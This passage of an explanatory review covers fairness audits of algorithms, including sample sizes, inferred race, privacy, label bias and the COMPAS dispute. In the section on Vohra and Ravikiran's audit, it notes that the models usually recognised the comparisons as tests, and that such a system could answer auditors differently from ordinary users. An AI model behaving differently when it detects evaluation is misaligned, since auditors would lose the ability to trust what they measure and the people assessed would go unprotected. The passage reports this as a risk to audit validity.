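where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For the scan reader, with a tolerance of zero, this is 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385 patients per group. An auditor with only 100 per group would have roughly a 30% chance of detecting the 10-point gap, and so would miss it about seven times in ten. A tolerance of 5 points halves the difference that the test has to detect and quadruples the sample, to about 1,540 per group.

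Comparing error rates usually takes more cases than comparing selection rates, because each error rate is calculated from only some of the patients. To detect a gap between true positive rates of 75% and 65%, the auditor needs about 540 patients per group if 60% of them have the disease, but about 6,500 if only 5% do. In an example using census income data, Singh and colleagues found that testing the gap in true positive rates took about 1.6 times as many cases as testing the gap in selection rates.

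Some groups may be too small for any test to detect bias. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for a given group size and overall rate of negative outcomes, the smallest share of negative outcomes in the group that would be significant evidence of bias. In a very small group, even a share of 100% may not be enough. If a tool flags half of all patients but nobody in a group of four, the result is not significant at the 5% level, because chance alone would produce it 6.25% of the time. Audits that combine sex with race run into this problem because some of the resulting groups have only a handful of members.

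Testing many groups increases the risk of finding bias where there is none. An auditor who makes 36 comparisons at the 5% significance level should expect about two false alarms even if the system is perfectly fair. The usual corrections require stronger evidence for each comparison, and therefore larger samples.

### What a null result can rule out

A well-designed audit that finds no bias can still put an upper bound on how large the bias might be. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five recent models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. Within each area, the cases differed only in the person's name, and the models rated them, accepted or rejected them, or ranked them four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction.

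Vohra and Ravikiran also checked how large a bias their tests could miss. An earlier study of charitable aid had reported that models ranked one minority group 0.067 places lower than White applicants. In hiring, after collecting extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty of more than 0.052 places. In lending and emergency care, they could detect only penalties of at least 0.132 and 0.232 places, so they could have missed one of the size reported in the earlier study. They also added artificial disparities to the emergency care rankings to test their method. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 from zero.

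Their study also shows that an audit's design can easily distort its result. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, which is at least comparable to any demographic effect in the rankings, so an auditor who always listed one group first could mistake the effect of order for bias. When the four candidates in a ranking were identical except for their names, the models always returned a tie. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence of racial fairness. The models also usually recognised these comparisons as tests, and a system that recognises a test could answer auditors differently from ordinary users.

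Audit results also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. Of four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Auditors who report the model's version and the test date at least let readers judge whether the result still applies.

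### When the auditor has the wrong mix of people

The sample-size formulas assume that the auditor's inputs resemble the people on whom the provider uses the system, but an auditor who writes or borrows the inputs may not know that mix of people. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) call the resulting error population bias. They measure the mismatch between the auditor's mix of inputs and the provider's by the total variation distance, α, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes assign to any set of inputs. They prove that for some models and mixes at distance α, the auditor's estimate of the gap is wrong by exactly α.

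The proof constructs such a case, which translates easily into lending. Suppose a model approves half of men and half of women, except on applications with an unusual code, where it approves every man and no woman. No real applicant has the code, so the true gap is zero. If a share α of the auditor's invented applications has it, the auditor finds

men: (1 − α) ÷ 2 + α

women: (1 − α) ÷ 2

and therefore a gap of α. With the code on a fifth of the applications, the auditor would report approval rates of 60% and 40% for a lender that treats its actual applicants equally.

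The theorem shows that a mismatch can cause an error of this size, not that it always does. The error can also exceed α. For example, if a group makes up 10% of applicants and the auditor gets 5% of the overall mix wrong, all of it within that group, then half of the group's cases are wrong and its estimated selection rate could be off by as much as 50 percentage points.

One test with real data used a model trained on Californian census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in California was 0.01, but estimates based on people from another state were wrong by about 0.13 on average. An auditor using data from any of six states (Nebraska, South Dakota, Wyoming, North Dakota, Idaho and Utah) would have reached the wrong verdict on the model.

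That verdict depends on a questionable threshold. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues translate the four-fifths rule into a maximum gap of 0.2, but the rule concerns a ratio, and the two agree only if the higher selection rate is 100%. If the higher rate is 40%, the rule allows a gap of only 8 points. With a stricter threshold, the verdict might have been wrong for more states. The average error of 13 points is more informative because it does not depend on the threshold.

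Collecting more cases does not correct population bias. In a further experiment, the simulated auditor drew each attribute uniformly from its possible values, and the estimate converged on a wrong value as the number of queries grew. Few real auditors would choose inputs so crudely, but the state comparison shows that using data on real people from the wrong state can also produce a wrong estimate.

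The paper's remedy requires the provider's help. The auditor specifies the protected attribute and the number of records wanted. The provider runs the model on its own data, then either adds random noise to the records or generates synthetic ones with similar statistics, and releases the result. This provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect what the provider releases. In the experiments, the method gave much better estimates than the uniform queries, but the main comparisons used a weak privacy setting, under which one person's data could change the probability of a given release by a factor of about 22,000. Stronger privacy made the estimates less accurate. The auditor also can't query the model directly and has to trust that the provider ran it honestly.

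### Causes, intentions and correct answers

If only the name changed and the answer changed with it, a paired test shows that the name made the difference, provided the system does not answer at random, but it does not show why the model reacts to names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later efforts to align models with human values moved them from favouring White names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality. Their results fit that explanation, but they did not compare any model before and after such training, and changes in the training data might have had the same effect. An auditor who sees only "yes" or "no" also misses any shift too small to change the decision, which the probabilities behind the answer could reveal.

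Outputs reveal even less about a developer's intent. Cen and Alur note that much of US law considers intent when deciding who is culpable. Two developers could release models with the same 2-point gap, even though one never checked for it and the other reduced it from 10 points. An auditor could not discover this difference by querying the models.

An auditor cannot measure error rates without knowing the correct answers. Gao and colleagues could show that a model treated identical candidates differently, but not which decision was right, because nobody had established whether the fictitious candidate deserved an interview. Paired tests are difficult for the scan reader, because the auditor cannot easily change a patient's sex in a scan and leave everything else the same. To test that tool for missed disease, the auditor needs real scans from both sexes and a reliable record of who was ill.

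## Group membership and case records

A hospital that uses the scan reader already has the scans and diagnoses needed to test it for missed disease, so an auditor who receives these records does not have to write or borrow test cases. If the records cover everyone the tool assessed, they also remove population bias, because they reflect the actual mix of patients.

### Totals and individual records

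The hospital could release totals for each group, or individual records with one row per patient. The most useful totals are the numbers of patients in each group who were flagged or not flagged, with and without the diagnosis. Statisticians call these four counts a confusion matrix. In 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared confusion matrices for men and women to investigate an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to *Access Denied*, the comparison served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government, although the auditors had no data on individuals and could not query the model.

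Individual records help an auditor work out why a gap exists. Suppose the scan reader flags 60% of patients over 60 and 20% of younger ones, whichever group they belong to. If 750 of the 1,000 patients in group A are over 60, and 500 of the 1,000 in group B, then

group A: 60% × 750 + 20% × 250 = 500 flags

group B: 60% × 500 + 20% × 500 = 400 flags

An auditor with only the totals would see the original flag rates of 50% and 40%, a 10-point gap, while one with case records could see that the gap disappears among patients of similar age. The hospital could also release totals split by age, but only if someone thought to ask for them. Ten characteristics with three categories each produce 59,049 combinations, which is too many to tabulate usefully, and a count of only one or two patients might reveal who those patients are.

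### Audits with limited data

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher simulated auditors with three kinds of access to data:

- Confusion matrices only, as in the Dutch case.
- Individual records with predictions. The auditor knows each person's group and true outcome, and either receives the model's predictions or queries the model for them. ProPublica, a news organisation, had records of this kind in 2016 when it audited COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend.
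- Individual records without predictions. The auditor knows the type of model and its settings, but not its weights, and trains a replica. La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit group, replicated a benefit fraud model in 2023, though it had to test the replica on made-up profiles.

The researchers used two datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the model predicts who will reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 low-income people in New York State, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. For parole, they measured the parity gap between Black and White people. For insurance, they measured the average odds difference between White people and a combined group of Black and Native American people. Both models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers also created high-gap versions by changing people's recorded race.

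The researchers randomly split the records 100 times, each time using 70% to train the model and 30% to audit it. An audit with complete data gave a baseline 95% interval for the gap. The researchers then degraded the data and calculated the share of new estimates that fell inside that interval.

Some of the damage came from measures that providers take to protect privacy. Data minimisation means sharing only what the audit needs, for example a random sample of people (subsampling) or fewer columns (features). Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones statistically. Differential privacy limits each person's influence on a release by adding random noise. Formally, for any two datasets that differ by one person, and any set of possible releases,

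probability of a release in the set from one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability of a release in the set from the other

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, one person's record can change the probability of a release by a factor of at most 1.65.

Confusion matrices stood up to this noise well. With the full audit samples (about 7,750 people for parole and 66,525 for insurance), every estimate fell inside the baseline interval at ε = 0.5. With only 1,000 people, the share in the high-gap versions dropped to 41% for parole and 8% for insurance. But much of that drop comes from the small sample, because even 1,550 parole records with no noise at all managed only 50%. (The published low-gap figures for 1,000 and 5,000 people are identical throughout, which looks like a copying error.)

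Individual records were more fragile. The table gives the share of estimates inside the baseline interval, and the ranges cover both datasets and both gap sizes.

| What happened to the records | With predictions | Without predictions (replica) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 30% | 64–72% | 65–70% |
| Random sample of 3% | 18–24% | 19–26% |
| Least important feature missing | 12–93% | under 1% to 66% |
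| 1% of key values missing in the disadvantaged group | 49–95% | under 1% to 65% |
| 20% of key values missing in the disadvantaged group | under 1% to 24% | under 1% to 64% |
| Synthetic data | under 1% to 7% | under 1% to 8% |

The score is strict, since an estimate can miss a narrow interval and still lead the auditor to the right conclusion. The researchers found that complete and reasonably large samples usually did lead to the right conclusion, but small samples were more likely to mislead. When the true parole gap was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed the wrong group as disadvantaged.

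Missing features matter because the auditor has to run the model on incomplete records. In the high-gap versions, missing features pulled the estimates towards zero, and losing an important one could hide the gap altogether. If the provider instead supplies the model's original predictions, withholding features doesn't change the measured gap. Auditors who want only selection rates and error rates should therefore ask for those predictions first.

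A replica did about as well as the real predictions when both had the same number of test records. But the auditor used 70% of its records to train the replica, so the first row of the table shows the replica's best case. For parole, the auditor would have needed about 160% more data to get 90% of estimates inside the interval. The test also favored the replica, because the simulated auditor knew the model's settings and had data from the same source. Because of model multiplicity, a real provider's model could treat groups differently from a replica that someone else trained.

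Synthetic data did worst. The researchers tried four generators, and whenever the real data contained a gap, the synthetic data understated it. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, made it look as if the groups were treated equally, however large the true gap was. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that synthetic data should not replace real data in fairness audits.

Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, are more optimistic. They propose that an auditor turn the real records into synthetic ones on receipt and then discard the originals, and they report that this allows meaningful fairness evaluations on three datasets, including COMPAS. The choice of generator may explain part of the disagreement. Theirs tries to preserve the number of people with each combination of attributes. If it preserves the counts for each combination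 of group, prediction and true outcome, the fairness measures will be right, but the auditor could have got the same measures from a noisy confusion matrix. To help explain a gap, the synthetic records would also have to preserve other relationships.

### When nobody recorded the group

All these simulated auditors knew which group each person belonged to. In real records, this information is often missing or wrong. Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen (2025), in *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data*, cite a New York City healthcare system in which 57.9% of 2.5 million patients had no race or ethnicity on file. Among patients who recorded their own race or ethnicity, 66.5% chose different categories from those in their health record. Clerks have sometimes assigned a patient's race based on surname or appearance. In other fields, the law restricts collection of this information.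 American lenders, for example, generally may not ask about race except for mortgages.

Auditors can try to infer the missing information. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

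Suppose that half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. One of them lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 White Americans. The probability that this person is Black is 0.5 × 3 ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), or 75%. A later version of this method also uses first names.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address, to look for discrimination in car loans. New York City, however, bars inferred demographic data from its audits of hiring tools. BISG needs detailed tables of names by race, which few other countries have. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the tables with lists of names typical of each group, which a language model can write. The paper tests this approach on American voters and on religious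 sects in Lebanon.

BISG assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames have nothing to do with where they live. This assumption fails when relatives live near each other. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. Its labels were correct for 86.1% of the voters labelled White and 73.9% of those labelled Black, which they describe as relatively high accuracy. But of the voters who called themselves Black, the method labelled only 64.7% as Black and 32.3% as White.

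### How wrong labels change a gap

The scan reader flags 50% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose the auditor has to infer the groups, that 80% of the people in each inferred group really belong there, and that the errors have nothing to do with the flags. The auditor then finds

inferred group A: 80% × 50% + 20% × 40% = 48%

inferred group B: 80% × 40% + 20% × 50% = 42%

The 10-point gap appears as 6 points, and the impact ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.875. A tool right on the four-fifths line would look comfortably above it. The auditor would also need about 1,075 people per group to detect the smaller gap reliably, instead of 385. The general formula, which follows from a result that Chasalow and colleagues derive, is

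measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of wrong labels in inferred group A − share of wrong labels in inferred group B)

The measured gap shrinks more when the minority is small. If 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority, a method that correctly classifies 80% of each group will label 260 people as minority members, 80 correctly and 180 wrongly. The same 10-point gap would then appear as only 2.8 points.

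A gap can also grow if the errors are related to the outcome. Xin and colleagues matched the North Carolina voters with average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than White voters'. Wrong labels alone would have reduced this gap to $1.71, but the gap by inferred race was $3.42, probably because address affects both the premium and the label. BISG tends to assign people to the largest group where they live, so the voters it labelled Black came disproportionately from mostly Black areas, where premiums tended to be higher. This is a hard case for BISG because race could be linked to these premiums only through ZIP code, age and sex.

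Auditors can reduce the errors by using the probabilities instead of giving everyone the most likely label. Someone with a 75% probability of being Black and a 25% probability of being White adds 0.75 to the Black count and 0.25 to the White count. When Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's voters, using labels overstated the White share by 5.8 percentage points, while using probabilities understated it by 1.4.

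*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) proves that even accurate probabilities of race give a biased estimate of the gap between groups if their errors are related to the outcome, and that more data will not help. The paper's correction, BIRDiE, assumes that surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. That may be reasonable for a scan reader, which is never given a name, but it would be risky for a hiring tool that processes CVs, since its output may depend on the name itself.

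A confidence interval reflects little of the error in inferred group membership. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) finds that uncertainty in BISG's probabilities adds very little to the standard error, and that BISG's errors are probably mostly statistical bias. An auditor with a million inferred records could therefore publish a narrow interval around a wrong estimate. The best check is to compare inferred and self-reported groups for at least some of the people assessed.

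### Audits with partly missing groups

Providers often know the group membership of only some people. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) studies audits that compare several ways of making a model fairer and then recommend one. Tomar ran these audits on four prediction tasks with US census data, hiding between 20% and 100% of the labels for race and sex. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases, but it changed more often, in 53.8% of cases, when Tomar kept every label and reran the audit with a different random seed.

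This does not mean that auditors can do without the labels, because Tomar hid them only from the methods that adjust the model and kept all of them for measuring the gaps and choosing between methods. A real auditor would lack them for measurement too. The reruns also drew different samples of people, so they varied more than the audits with hidden labels did. Still, the comparison shows that a figure such as 37.3% means little unless the reader knows how much the result varies between reruns.

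Tomar's proposed standard would have an audit report state nine things:

1. every method it compared;
2. the rule for choosing between them, including how much accuracy it would give up;
3. which methods produced identical predictions;
4. how often the result changes on a rerun with complete labels;
5. how many people have a known group;
6. whether labels are missing at random or more often in some groups;
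7. the gaps for combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together;
8. accuracy in the worst-served group, next to accuracy overall;
9. which group is worst served, and how often that changes between reruns.

The sixth matters most for anyone measuring a gap. If patients who decline to state their race are also the ones the tool serves badly, the gap among those who answered will be wrong, and auditors won't be able to tell from the remaining records. The eighth matters because a report that gives only the gaps can make a less accurate tool look like an improvement. In Tomar's tests, setting a separate cut-off for each group narrowed the gaps but lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-served group.

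### Whether auditors should infer gender at all

Inference is inaccurate, and it may also wrong the people it classifies. In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) accept this objection for gender but still defend some uses. They call a prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender. By that standard, every gender prediction is illegitimate to some degree because it treats gender as something others can infer from a name or a face. It can also misgender people, and it reinforces categories that leave out many nonbinary people.

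Dong and Wang point out that a recruiter who discriminates while reading CVs reacts to the gender a name suggests, which may differ from the applicant's own. Perceived gender is therefore the valid measure for that kind of discrimination, and an auditor can estimate it by asking recruiters which gender each name suggests to them. Auditors can use these estimates to detect unequal treatment of women, but not discrimination against transgender and nonbinary people.

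Some researchers would allow imputation, their term for inference used only to describe groups, when no reasonable alternative exists and the audit could bring a real benefit. The auditor should define narrowly what to infer, use suitable evidence, and report only aggregate results, preferably calculated from probabilities. Others reject even this kind of inference when it is based on real people's names.

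The argument is persuasive for a hiring tool that reads names, but it does not easily apply to the scan reader. If the scan reader misses more disease in women, the cause is more likely to be anatomy or the training scans than how anyone perceives a name. A name would then be only a rough substitute for the patient's sex, and some patients would be mislabelled.

### The privacy objection

Collecting or inferring group membership also creates sensitive data that someone could misuse. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) warn in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* that outsiders might identify individuals from published totals, an organisation might reuse the data to discriminate, and users might stop trusting the organisation. These harms fall hardest on the people the audit is meant to protect. Yuan and Wang add that auditors who hold such data become targets for hackers.

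The basic reply is that nobody can detect or correct a gap between groups without some information about the groups. Osoba and colleagues, who work at LinkedIn, also describe a system that the company uses to limit the risk. Only about 6% of its American members have stated their race, and they are not a random sample, so the company combines their answers with BISG probabilities. It works as follows:

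1. The testing team calculates the race probabilities. It first randomly changes some of the self-reported answers, so that no record reliably reveals what a member said.
2. The product team supplies the algorithm's scores and outcomes.
3. Both teams encrypt members' identities in a way that lets them match records without seeing whose they are.
4. The testing team adds up the encrypted scores, weighted by the race probabilities, without decrypting them.
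5. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data on individuals.

LinkedIn's system never assigns anyone a single race, and *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), an earlier description of the system, reports that members can opt out. The system shows that a large company can measure gaps between racial groups without keeping a record of each user's race. But encryption does not correct errors in BISG's estimates, and LinkedIn teams wrote both papers, so outsiders still have to trust the company's account of the results.

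An outside organisation could hold the demographic data instead. Xin and colleagues point to British government work on such intermediaries, which would link people's own answers about their demographics to a provider's records and run the comparison without giving the answers to the provider. This would avoid the errors that come from inferring demographics and would suit an independent audit better, if enough people in every group are willing to answer and the intermediary can keep their data safe.

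## The reference standard for a correct answer

An auditor who compares error rates is checking a tool's outputs against somebody's judgement of the right answer, so the comparison can be no more reliable than that judgement. The scan reader found 75% of the disease that doctors had diagnosed in each group. Suppose the hospital takes biopsies from every patient. The biopsies confirm all the doctors' diagnoses, but they also reveal disease in 120 patients in group B whom the doctors had called healthy. The tool had flagged only 12 of these patients.

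| Group B | By doctors' diagnoses | By biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with disease | 480 | 600 |
| True positive rate | 360 of 480 = 75% | 372 of 600 = 62% |
| False positive rate | 40 of 520 = 7.7% | 28 of 400 = 7% |

The biopsies change nothing in group A, where the tool still detects 450 of 600 cases, or 75%. The tool therefore misses far more disease in group B, and the two groups' rates looked equal only because of the labels. The biopsies also show that disease is equally common in both groups, at 60%, which removes the best defence of the tool's lower flag rate for group B.

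Missed diagnoses do not always distort a comparison. If the tool had flagged 90 of the 120 overlooked patients, the true positive rate in group B would have stayed at 75%. It flagged only 12, which is plausible for a tool trained on similar doctors' diagnoses, since it would learn to miss the same kinds of patients.

An auditor can sometimes expose the problem without biopsying everyone. Suppose a follow-up study suggests that doctors miss about 120 cases in group B. The tool flagged only 40 of the patients whom doctors called healthy, so it can have found at most 400 of the 600 cases, or 67%, which is enough to rule out equal detection.

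### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Researchers call this problem label bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of underdiagnosis among people with poor access to care, and warns that partly automated labelling is especially likely to reinforce existing biases.

Bad labels can exaggerate a performance gap between groups as well as hide one. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, trained a model to outline breast tumours on MRI scans, with 349 women in each of three age groups. They scored each outline by its overlap with a reference outline, where 1 is a perfect match. Against outlines by expert radiologists, the model averaged 0.770 for the oldest group and 0.730 for the youngest, a gap of 0.040. The same model's gap was 0.056, 40%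 larger, when scored against outlines that an existing program had drawn. Parikh et al. call this the "biased ruler" effect.

The 40% figure is rough, because each gap has a standard error of about 0.016 with groups of this size. The expert outlines may also be less accurate for younger women, whose denser breast tissue can hide the edge of a tumour from radiologists too. But the machine-made labels caused further problems in training, and a model trained on them had a gap of 0.066 when measured against the experts' outlines.

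Auditors who have no trustworthy labels can still search for suspicious ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests statistical measures that can show which group has more labelling errors and in which direction those errors tend. It presents the results as signs of possible bias, not estimates of how many labels are wrong. The measures become less reliable when nearly all of a group's labels share the same error.

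A small set of carefully checked labels gives more direct evidence. In the scan example, 120 of the 520 undiagnosed patients in group B (23%) were ill. Biopsies of 100 randomly chosen undiagnosed patients from group B would probably find between 15 and 31 cases, while the same check in group A would find none.

### Cost in place of health

Label bias can also arise when a developer chooses to predict something that is easier to measure than the thing that matters. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration. The researchers had risk scores, self-reported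 race, insurance claims and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted medical costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less, probably in part because of barriers to getting care. An accurate forecast of costs therefore understated Black patients' needs. An auditor who used cost rather than health as the reference standard would have missed this bias.

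To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| What the model predicted | Black patients' share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
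| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The study's better-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The simulation replaces healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin are equally ill. None of the three trained models produced a share close to 46.5%.

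The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. The new label reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, by 84%.

The researchers found the gap using scores, race and health records, and explained it by knowing what the algorithm predicted, which a provider can disclose in one sentence. They did not need the model's weights. The health measure counts diagnosed conditions, so it may miss illness in people with less access to care, and the true gap could be larger. The blood pressure and laboratory results help with this problem, but only for patients who had the tests.

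### An expert grade that misses pain

A clinical standard can fail one group even when experts apply it correctly. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago in studies of white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. This difference had suggested that the extra pain came from outside the knee, such as from stress.

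In 2021, researchers tested that explanation with data on 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported, instead of the radiologist's grade. They used 25,049 X-rays of 2,877 people for training and 11,320 X-rays of the other 1,295 for testing.

Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it (95% interval: 3% to 16%). The gap was 6.1 points among patients with the same score from the network, so that score accounted for 43% (33% to 56%). The network's advantage over the grade shrank by about half when the researchers left Black patients out of the training data.

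The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful disease that the standard grade missed. An auditor who counted the grade as correct would have marked the network wrong in exactly the cases where it picked up those signs. The choice of standard could also affect treatment. If surgeons required both severe pain and an X-ray rated severe, using the network's score instead of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement from 11% to 22%.

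The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not identify which features it used. It also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it is unlikely to have simply recognised patients' race. Reported pain is an imperfect standard too, because people may describe similar pain differently.

### One set of records, two verdicts

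Auditors can agree on the reference standard and still reach opposite conclusions. The COMPAS tool scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of new arrests over the next two years, counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

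| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| False positive rate: scored 5 or more, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate: scored under 5, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value: arrested again, among those scored 5 or more | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |

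ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their White counterparts to get a high score. Northpointe, which sold the tool, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the judges who used the tool, and that the defendants it wrongly classified would see it very differently.

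The figures on both sides are correct, and simple arithmetic connects them. From the definitions of the rates,

false positive rate = base rate ÷ (1 − base rate) × (1 − predictive value) ÷ predictive value × true positive rate

A tool with a predictive value of 61% and a true positive rate of 63% in both groups would still have false positive rates of 43% for Black defendants and 26% for White defendants, given the base rates in the table. As long as the base rates differ, no tool that produces false positives can equalise all three measures. More access to COMPAS would not have settled the argument over whether its scores should be equally reliable for both groups or its mistakes equally common.

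The rule for counting new arrests also affected the results. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates and predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the error had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates.

### Arrests and crimes

Both sides in that dispute counted a new arrest as a new crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that an arrest also depends on where the police look. The limited evidence it cites suggests that policing explains little of the racial gap in arrests for violent crime. Policing matters more for drug arrests. Black Americans are more than twice as likely as White Americans to be arrested for drug offences, although surveys indicate that White Americans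 are at least as likely to use or sell drugs.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of re-arrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. In its example, someone who lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be re-arrested, so a model that uses the neighbourhood will predict re-arrest better. But the model will also wrongly suggest that the person is more likely to reoffend.

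Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many unrecorded crimes it would take to overturn a finding. For simplicity, they assumed that every arrest reflected a real offence and that only White defendants had unrecorded ones. On ProPublica's data, COMPAS passes a test of calibration, meaning Black and White defendants with the same score have similar re-arrest rates. It could fail if as few as 20 White defendants had reoffended without being caught. In this worst case, all 20 have a score of 8, where the two groups' re-arrest rates already differed most. When the researchers limited how many could share a score, the number rose to 30.

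They also considered the possibility that both groups reoffended at the same rate, which would mean that another 12% of White defendants had reoffended without an arrest. Under most assumptions about how many of those people had high or low scores, the racial gaps in error rates would be larger than published, so nobody can dismiss the gaps as a by-product of different arrest rates.

The same uncertainty can also cast doubt on a finding of bias. A score that the researchers built from Pennsylvania sentencing records seemed to overstate the risk that White offenders posed, but it could be well calibrated if 6.9% of White reoffenders had escaped arrest. An auditor who has only arrest records should publish this kind of calculation next to the measured gap, so that readers can see how easily the finding would change.

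### Outcomes that nobody observed

Some outcomes are missing because an earlier decision prevented them. If a judge denies bail, the court doesn't find out whether the defendant would have offended on bail, and if a lender rejects an applicant, it doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Researchers call these selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that they affect many decisions that screen people in or out, well beyond criminal justice.

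Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 540 of them repay. The auditor wants to know what share of reliable borrowers got a loan. If none of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, the answer is 540 of 540, or 100%. If all of them would have, it is 540 of 940, or 57%. In a second group, the lender approves 800 of 1,000 and 720 repay, so the answer is between 78% and 100%. The ranges overlap, so the auditor cannot tell which group's reliable borrowers were more likely to get a loan, and more records of approved loans would not help. The auditor can still compare the selection rates of 60% and 80%, because they don't depend on whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

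An audit of the scan reader would have the same problem if the hospital biopsied only the patients the tool flagged. The hospital would find the 12 overlooked patients in group B whom the tool had flagged, but none of the other 108. The measured true positive rate in group B would be 372 of 492, or 75.6%. Although biopsies are more accurate, using them this way would make the tool look slightly better in the group where it misses the most disease.

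An auditor can try to fill in the missing outcomes with a model trained on the known ones, an approach that *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines. This usually assumes that accepted and rejected people with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same outcomes. The assumption fails if the loan officer noticed something not in the file.

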